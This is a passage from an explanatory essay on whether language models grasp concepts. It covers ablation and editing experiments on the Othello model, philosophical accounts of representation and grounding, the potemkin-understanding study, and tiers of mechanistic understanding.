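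Ablation shows that the normal output depends on whatever the researcher removed, but it is difficult to remove only one thing. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of a model that has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". If an ablation makes the two forms equally likely, it may have removed the information that the subject is singular, but it may also have destroyed information about which words belong together.

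How the predictions change also matters. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it relies on information about grammatical number, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. A switch from "is" to "was" would also be an error, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses number. Similarly, setting both entries to zero in the toy model ruins the prediction without showing what the second entry does.

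An ablation can also miss information that the model uses, because removing one copy may have no effect if the model stores the same information in another form. Setting a value to zero is risky because zero may be far outside its normal range. Replacing the value with its average is safer, and Harding suggests comparing the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

Swapping usually gives the strongest evidence, because the model produced the inserted state and the researcher can predict a specific new answer. The experiments on weekday circles and line lengths worked in a similar way. But an internal vector carries many properties. If one text is in English and about a bird, and the other is in French and about a fish, swapping the whole vector doesn't show which difference mattered. Swapping only part of it can create a vector that no text would produce.

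### A board inside the model

The best-known test of this kind uses the small Othello model whose internal board researchers could read once they probed for "my" and "your" discs. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

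Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible openings.

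Li and colleagues used small non-linear networks as probes to read the board, and these misjudged 1.7 per cent of squares in the best layer. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), points out that the probe itself might have computed the board. However, the same kind of probe misjudged about 26 per cent of squares when Li and colleagues applied it to an untrained network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) weakened the objection further by using linear probes for "my" and "your" pieces, which are much less able to compute a board themselves.

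*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a stricter baseline, the share of the board that someone could predict without working out which discs change colour. It finds that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when the probes label discs "mine" and "yours".

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the model's vector x in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted:

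x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient is how fast the error changes with each entry of x. The researchers repeated the adjustment in later layers, which would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Nanda and colleagues made a simpler edit by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every layer.

If N moves are legal on the edited board, the model's N most likely moves should be exactly those. The table gives the average number of errors per board, counting illegal moves in the top N and legal moves missing from it.

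| Edit | Errors after the edit | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: boards that legal play can reach | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues: boards that legal play can't reach | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues: changing a disc's owner | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erasing a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means that at most 6 boards in 100 had any mistake.

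These edits are a form of steering, but they give much better evidence than steering usually does, because merely damaging the model would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves for a different board. The unreachable boards put the model in states it never normally enters. This is often a weakness of steering, but here it makes the test harder to pass, because the rules determine the right moves and the model can't have learned them from a game with that board.

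### Many local rules

The edits show that the internal board affects the model's moves, but they don't show how the model works out the board. A person could work it out by replaying the game one move at a time. A model with eight layers has too few steps to do this for a 60-move game.

OthelloGPT seems to rely partly on many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs, this neuron shifts the model's internal board towards "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4. The rule applies regardless of who owned those discs, so it will sometimes be wrong.

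Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When they replaced these rule-like neurons with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves well. When they removed the neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

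In a narrower ablation, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns of discs for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. They then switched off the neurons that the trees linked to one of the patterns. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions with that pattern, but in only 8 per cent of positions with the other pattern. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But the move often stayed fairly likely without them, so the model must have other ways of finding it.

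Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board first became correct. Late in the game, most squares are full and each empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler shortcuts may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

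The training games also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a model trained on championship games. When two openings lead to the same board, the same moves are legal next, but this model predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games didn't have these problems. Yet Li and colleagues' probes could read about 91 per cent of squares correctly from a model trained on championship games. So a model may not treat the board as the state of the game even when probes can read most of the squares.

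Other results suggest a more unified representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that the directions for different squares share a structure that combines a square with its owner. These findings are compatible with local rules, because many separate rules can together produce an orderly board.

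### When does an internal state represent something?

Harding sets out three conditions for saying that a pattern of internal activity represents a property, and turns each into a test.

The first condition is information. Let Z be the property, such as whether a text is about a bird, and let h be the model's internal vector. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know h. A probe's average loss on unseen texts can't, in expectation, be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the texts are about birds, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits.

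The second condition, use, requires an ablation that makes every plausible probe for Z less certain while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. The model's output must then get worse in the way expected from losing Z. Nobody can test every probe or every other property, so Harding treats this as an ideal that experiments can approach.

The third condition is that the state could misrepresent the property. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by changing the internal state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, it had misrepresented the word. Harding includes this condition because representations should help explain a model's failures as well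 as its successes.

Philosophers disagree about whether the misrepresentation condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes. Harding doesn't present the conditions as a complete definition, and applies them only relative to a particular task.

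### Tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) asks whether a model can know a rule that nobody has written into it. A system such as Cyc stores its rules explicitly. At the other extreme, a system can behave as a rule describes without containing anything that corresponds to the rule. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which lies between these extremes.

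The main requirement for tacit knowledge is that a model's related answers have a common cause. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" and many similar prompts with "Paris". It has tacit knowledge of where the tower is only if one internal mechanism produces all these answers, in which case changing that mechanism should change them all. If the model had memorised each answer separately, changing one would leave the rest as they were.

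Davies also required all the relevant inputs to share an internal property that activates the mechanism. Neural networks fail this test, Davies argued, because context changes how they represent a word. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar enough for the network to process them in the same way.

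Budding's main evidence comes from work by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original values piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, is a form of swapping because it puts states from an intact run into a damaged one. The results suggested that the answer depended on components in the middle layers that process each token separately.

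Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of one such component to change a fact. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged.

This is fairly good evidence that a single change can redirect many answers, but weaker evidence about where the model stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the places causal tracing had identified. A strong new association might also override the old fact without replacing it. Budding therefore calls the evidence preliminary.

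### Does the Othello model represent the board?

For the model trained on random games, Harding's first condition clearly holds, because linear probes recover nearly the whole board. The edits are good evidence that the model uses this information. Which moves are legal depends on many squares, so the model could hardly have predicted the right moves if editing the representation of one square had scrambled the others. An experiment closer to Harding's test would make the model's representation of who owns a square ambiguous, then check whether its predictions become less certain only for the moves that depend on that square.

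The edits also show that the internal board can be wrong, because after an edit, the model chooses moves for a board that doesn't match the game it was given. To explain the mistakes the model makes without edits, researchers would need to find positions where it picks an illegal move and test whether correcting the internal board fixes the choice.

Budding distinguishes knowledge of the board from knowledge of the rules. Editing the model's internal state for one square changes its predictions for all the moves that depend on that square, so that state is a common cause of many predictions. For the rule about trapping discs, however, one neuron handles A4, B4 and C4, and other neurons handle other places on the board. The model therefore seems to have tacit knowledge of many local rules, but there is no good evidence so far of a single general rule. For the championship model, even the evidence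 for knowledge of the board is weaker, because the same position could lead to different predictions depending on how the game had reached it.

A similar test for "bird" would change a model's internal state so that it treats an unfamiliar animal as a bird, then check whether its answers about feathers, eggs and flight change together. The steering experiments on WordNet categories and other hierarchies tested only which word or category name the model would predict next.

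## Does having this structure amount to grasping a concept?

Editing one square of the Othello model's internal board changes which moves the model predicts, which is good evidence that it uses a representation of the board. Whether it also grasps what an Othello board is, or a larger model grasps what a bird is, depends on what grasping a concept requires. Some philosophers think it requires the right relations to other concepts, others a connection to the things the concept is about, and others the ability to apply the concept and reason with it. The same finding about a model's internal structure can therefore matter a great deal on one view and not at all on another.

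A training objective specifies a result, not the mechanism that produces it, so the objective alone can't settle whether a model grasps a concept. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a model does nothing but predict tokens because training rewards it only for predicting the next one. Developers also train chatbots for other purposes after the prediction stage.

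### Concepts as places in a network

On conceptual-role views, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Someone who denied that bachelors are unmarried men, for example, wouldn't have the concept "bachelor", however often they used the word. Text contains many such relations, so a model could learn them without encountering the things they describe. The view is most convincing for concepts that people also learn mainly from words, such as "mortgage" or "quark".

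Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's role in a language model consists in how the model's internal states relate to each other. Researchers therefore have to examine those states, because they can't infer that role from the model's architecture or training data.

On this view, a model's internal structure bears directly on whether it grasps a concept, provided that the model uses that structure to get from one concept to another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how an active "cat" feature can lead later steps in the same layer to activate features for "mammal" and "furriness". Links of this kind would count towards grasp, but mere associations, such as the one models make between "beautiful" and "soft", would not, because neither concept follows from the other. Broken chains of inference count against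 grasp, as when Llama 3.1 8B's prototypes placed the dolphin among the cetaceans and then among the fish.

A network of relations may not be enough to fix what its members mean. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle look the same after a twelfth of a turn, so the circle alone can't determine which point is January. In text, December's link to "ski" and August's link to "beach" remove this ambiguity, so defenders of conceptual roles can argue that a large enough network fits the world in only one way. But "ski" and "beach" are also points in the network, and critics doubt that adding more points will ever connect it to snow or sand.

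### Concepts as links to the world

Stevan Harnad gave this doubt its best-known form in 1990, as Coelho Mollo and Millière recount in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). He described a person who knows no other language trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to anything outside the dictionary. Harnad concluded that the symbols in a classical AI program have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

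Bender and Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other person asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

Language models use vectors where older programs used symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that these vectors aren't arbitrary, because training shapes them to fit the way people use words. But patterns among words don't by themselves connect the vector for "bird" to actual birds. Researchers use "grounding" for at least five things, including links to perception and shared understanding between speakers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the relevant one here is reference, the connection that makes an internal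 state about birds rather than something else.

They reply that training can supply this connection. They draw on theories in which what a state represents depends on its causal history. A state represents birds if its function is to track birds, and it has that function if training kept it because it tracked them. They think some models meet this condition, particularly those trained further on people's judgements of their answers. Roughly, if the raters reward answers for being true, training keeps the states behind those answers because they match the world, not just because they match other text. Beckmann and Queloz add that a state with such a function can also fail to perform it, which allows for the possibility of error that many philosophers require of a concept.

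Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to things. They claim only that a model's states can be about the world, not that the model understands anything. Even this claim has a weakness, because raters also reward answers that merely sound true. The states' function might therefore be to track what raters believe.

On referential views, what a model's state is about depends on which things it responds to and why training produced it. Right angles, circles and trees can't show this, because a network that learned from records of an invented game could have the same geometry. Jerpelea's experiment is relevant because it shows a causal chain from the source of the text to the model's internal states. A ring in the process that generated the text led to a ring in the model, and text without the ring did not. The experiment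 doesn't show that the states have the function of tracking that source. If a supposed "bird" state responded only to the word "bird", that would count against its being about birds.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) assess language models against several theories of representation. Depending on the theory, a state represents a thing if it carries information about the thing, is caused by it, has the function of tracking it, or belongs to a set of states whose arrangement mirrors the arrangement of the things represented. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each theory. If they are right, sceptics can't easily deny that models represent things just by switching to another of these theories. But having a mind takes more than representing things. They also ask whether models have the stable dispositions to act that go with beliefs and desires,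 and find the evidence inconclusive.

### Concepts as abilities

On ability views, having the concept "bird" means being able to recognise birds and reason about them flexibly. How much ability this takes depends partly on how "concept" is defined, and Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats it as a theoretical term whose definition can be more or less demanding. A less demanding definition might require only that concepts combine freely with each other, which would include young children, computer systems and perhaps some animals. A more demanding one could add other features Shea finds in human thinking, such as working memory, monitoring one's own thoughts, and simulations that draw on the senses.

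Shea argues that current chatbots don't think in this richer way, but is unsure what would qualify as doing so. For instance, a model's learned map of how similar colours are to each other might count as a sensory system in which the model could run simulations. The vectors for colours in one OpenAI model roughly fit a colour wheel, but this doesn't show that the model uses them to simulate anything.

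Psychologists have long tested the abilities of subjects who can't explain themselves. After seeing a series of cats, for example, infants tend to look longer at a dog than at another cat, which suggests that they can tell the two apart long before they can define either. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, proposes drawing on tests from research on infants, animals and patients with brain injuries. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. This could mean that models lack concepts, or that abilities that normally go together in people can exist separately.

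On this view, internal structure matters only insofar as it helps researchers predict whether a model will handle cases unlike those in its training data. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle but can't do arithmetic with them, so the circle isn't evidence that it grasps how the week works.

### Defining a concept but failing to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model can define a concept well without understanding it, though teachers often take a good definition as a sign that a student has understood. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

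They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Suppose there are just two ways to misunderstand "haiku", a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. The table shows how people with each understanding would judge three poems, and how an imaginary model answers.

| Understanding of "haiku" | Poem with 5, 7, 5 syllables | Poem with 5, 8, 5 | Poem with 7, 5, 7 |
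|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Lines must have 5, 8, 5 syllables | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Any three lines will do | valid | valid | valid |
| Imaginary model | valid | invalid | valid |

Among people, only those with the correct understanding reject the poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables, so this one question is enough to test them. The model also rejects it but then accepts the poem with 7, 5 and 7. No human understanding would produce both answers, so the single question fails to detect the model's mistake.

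In general, let f be an interpretation of a concept, a function that gives 1 for valid examples and 0 for invalid ones. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people can have. A set of questions S is a keystone if no smaller set would do and

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every test question in S correctly but its own interpretation of the concept differs from the correct one, f*. A test designed for people is guaranteed to work for models only if any misunderstanding a model can have is one that people also have.

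Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. After defining a concept, each model had to judge whether examples fitted it, write examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Experts or the researchers graded most of the answers.

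The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. Guessing gets half the classification answers right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make a score of 1 mean chance. The table gives the error rate before doubling.

| Model | Errors in classifying | Errors in writing examples | Errors in editing |
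|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

A single definition may be too easy a test, so the researchers also simulated a stricter one, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly more reliable on further examples.

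A failure like this could come from a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or from conflicting ideas of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example, then asked in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. On average, the two answers conflicted in 11 per cent of cases. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text before answering.

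Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automated test, which gave a different result. When a model answered a question from the MMLU exam correctly, they had it write related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. For example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected the answer. The models' grades conflicted with what they were supposed to have produced 31 per cent of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test catches a mistake in either answering or grading but misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer.

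### Do people pass this test?

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the study tested no people. Students often memorise definitions for an exam without being able to apply them, so a correct definition isn't proof of understanding in people either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that people who can state the difference between odd and even numbers often mistake a number like 798 for an odd one, perhaps because two of its digits are odd. Few would conclude from this that they lack the concept of an even number.

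The post also criticises the doubled error rates as inflated and confusing. It halves the rates for all three tasks, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rates, so the 40 per cent rates for writing and editing examples stand. Even at the halved rates, the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models. People probably would fail less often, but without a human comparison nobody knows by how much.

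The post's author is more positive about the self-consistency tests but can't explain why they give different results. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3 when judging its own examples, but more in the automated test (25 per cent against 19 per cent). The two tests therefore don't seem to measure a single quality that one could call understanding.

Some of the failures may also have causes other than a poor grasp of the concept. Millière and Buckner warn that a system can be competent at something and still perform badly because of an unrelated obstacle. Rhymes and syllables depend on sound, and language models learn from tokens that don't record how words sound. A deaf reader could understand what a rhyme is and still choose words that don't rhyme. Missing information about sound can't explain the failures in game theory, though.

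On an ability view, these failures count directly against grasp. On a conceptual-role view, they matter to the extent that using a concept depends on drawing the right inferences. The failures hardly bear on what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

### Newer models

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat on models from 2026. AI systems have since proved theorems that had gone unproved for decades, which requires applying definitions exactly and not just stating them. This makes the old error rates a poor guide to current models, though it doesn't show that the same systems would write a correct slant rhyme.

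The closest later evidence is mixed. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's consistency tests, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, newer models' answers were usually, but not always, consistent with their earlier ones. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared two smaller models in a game where competing sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in about 27 per cent of 135 cases but followed it in only one. GPT-5-mini described it about as often and followed it in 7 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on the condition.

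In one condition, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9 per cent of cases and played it in 25.9 per cent, and the paper concludes that the gap between the two had closed. But its table still lists a gap of 14.8 per cent. These figures can both be right if the gap counts the cases in which the model described the right strategy but didn't play it. Of the 27 cases, the model would then have described the right strategy in seven and played it in seven, but done both in only three. Equal rates therefore don't show that the model plays the right strategy whenever it can describe it.

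*InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests whether models can apply an investor's decision rules as well as state them. It also reports a gap between the two, which is a sharp drop in weaker models but takes a different form in the best ones. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes such gaps to the transformer architecture, arguing that models develop separate pathways for explaining a procedure and for carrying it out. GPT-5-mini's improvement suggests that any such architectural barrier isn't absolute.

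*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) rejects the inference from particular failures to a general lack of understanding, because that inference treats thinking as all or nothing. This is a reasonable objection to sweeping conclusions, but the failures are still relevant because they can show which uses of a concept a model has mastered.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz also reject treating the question as all-or-nothing. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects, and each tier requires different evidence.

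| Tier | What the model connects | Evidence it requires | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions of the same thing | An internal feature that responds to all of them, responds strongly to little else, and affects the output | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Understanding of the state of the world | Concepts, as parts of facts | Internal links that supply the facts, or an internal state that changes as the facts change | The board in the Othello model |
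| Principled understanding | Many facts, under one rule | An internal mechanism that computes the rule and works on new cases | Addition on a circle in a small transformer |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It was most active only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks. When Anthropic researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about Claude's physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. As with other steering experiments, such an extreme setting doesn't show what the feature does in ordinary use.

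A sceptic could accept that the Othello board can be read from the model and still deny that the model understands it. A climate model produces jet streams that a classifier could find in its numbers, but nobody would conclude that the climate model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply by citing the linear probes and the edits to the board. They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, roughly reproducing the board's grid. They are cautious about this last result because earlier researchers had found a weaker version of the pattern in probes trained on random vectors.

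The clearest case of principled understanding comes from an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a circle of 113 positions. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The model first memorised the training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on sums it had never seen jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

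The researchers found that the model turned each number into an angle and added the angles. It then gave each possible answer c a score that is essentially

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and the sum runs over several circles, each with its own speed k. The correct answer makes every cosine equal to 1. The table uses two circles, with speeds chosen for illustration, to show why one isn't enough for 55 + 71.

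| Possible answer | Circle with k = 1 | Circle with k = 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.935 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 0.877 | 0.994 | 1.87 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, while the fast one barely separates 13 from 22. Together they give 13 the highest score, and the model's five circles make the difference clearer.

To confirm this, Nanda and colleagues switched off the parts of the network that add angles, then ran a separate test with everything except those parts switched off. The mechanism had formed gradually before accuracy jumped, and the jump came as the model lost its memorised answers. The jump happened only when training penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions.

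This is strong evidence that a network can replace a list of facts with a rule, but the network was tiny and learned only one task. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle, yet it works out months by ordinary addition. Finding a suitable shape in a larger model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to compute.

The rule was also fixed by the time training ended. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding and distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new rule while solving a problem. They note that models have done worse than people on puzzles designed to test fluid understanding. The experiments in which models inferred hidden processes from long strings of letters suggest some ability to learn new structure from a prompt, though this may not amount to grasping a rule.

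### Many mechanisms at once

Even when a model has a mechanism that deserves to count as understanding, it may produce its answer another way. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of good mechanisms, shortcuts and memorised text operating in parallel.

When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates a sum of around 92, others compute that it ends in 5 and in 95, and together they give 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name separately makes basketball more likely. Either route alone could sometimes produce a correct answer, so you can't tell from the answer how much each contributed.

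The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument that concludes that some apples are institutions than one with the same kind of logic and a sensible conclusion. People make similar mistakes, and psychologists have long argued that human thinking relies on shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases.

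Work by Merullo and colleagues suggests that some of these mechanisms can be separated. They looked for weights that affect a model's performance on many different inputs and weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second kind sharply reduced the model's ability to recite memorised text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

The question of whether a model grasps a concept may have no single answer, because the model could use a general "bird" feature for one question and a memorised sentence about canaries for another. If grasping a concept is an ability, this mixture matters only if it makes the model unreliable on new cases. If grasping requires seeing how things are connected, as Beckmann and Queloz assume, a memorised answer doesn't count even when it is correct. They therefore warn against trusting a model as one would trust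 a person who gave the same answers.

### Good output from disordered internals

A more radical worry is that training might not produce unified concepts at all. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. A representation is fractured if a network uses several disconnected mechanisms for one concept, such as one way of adding numbers for physics and another for calculus. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background.

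Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. A network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it over every point produces the whole image. Each unit inside the network also produces an image, which lets researchers see how the network builds the final one. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program bred new networks from the ones that had drawn them.

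One of these bred networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used standard training to make another network produce the same skull, then compared the two networks' internals. The bred network built the picture from orderly, reusable parts, while the trained one was far more disorganised. When they varied the networks' weights, those with more orderly internals could vary the underlying parts of a picture much better than the disorganised ones.

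*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two networks can give the same answer to every ordinary question and still respond differently when a researcher changes their internal states. Budding's test for tacit knowledge checks whether changing one mechanism changes all the related answers, so it could reveal a fractured concept when tests of output alone could not.

On a conceptual-role view, fracture would count against a model's grasping a concept, because the links that should belong to one concept would be split among several unconnected states. On an ability view, fracture would matter only if it caused failures, which Kumar and colleagues expect mainly where training examples are scarce. Fracture would hardly affect reference, since several separate states could all be about birds.

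The experiment shows that networks with identical output can have very different internals, but it did not measure language models. Each network learned only one picture, whereas a language model has to handle an enormous variety of text with the same weights and may gain more from reusing its mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues treat the picture networks as an analogy for large models. They also caution that other ways of using standard training might avoid the problem, and that its cause may be training towards a single fixed goal more than the training method itself.

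Evidence from transformers is mixed. The Othello model's separate rules for different parts of the board look like fracture, and so do the overlapping mechanisms that Claude uses for addition. But small transformers trained on several independent processes represented each process in its own plane, nearly orthogonal to the others, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same mechanism to find the end of a line whatever the line's width. The degree of fracture therefore probably varies from concept to concept, and researchers have tested too few everyday categories such as "bird" to know how unified their representations are.
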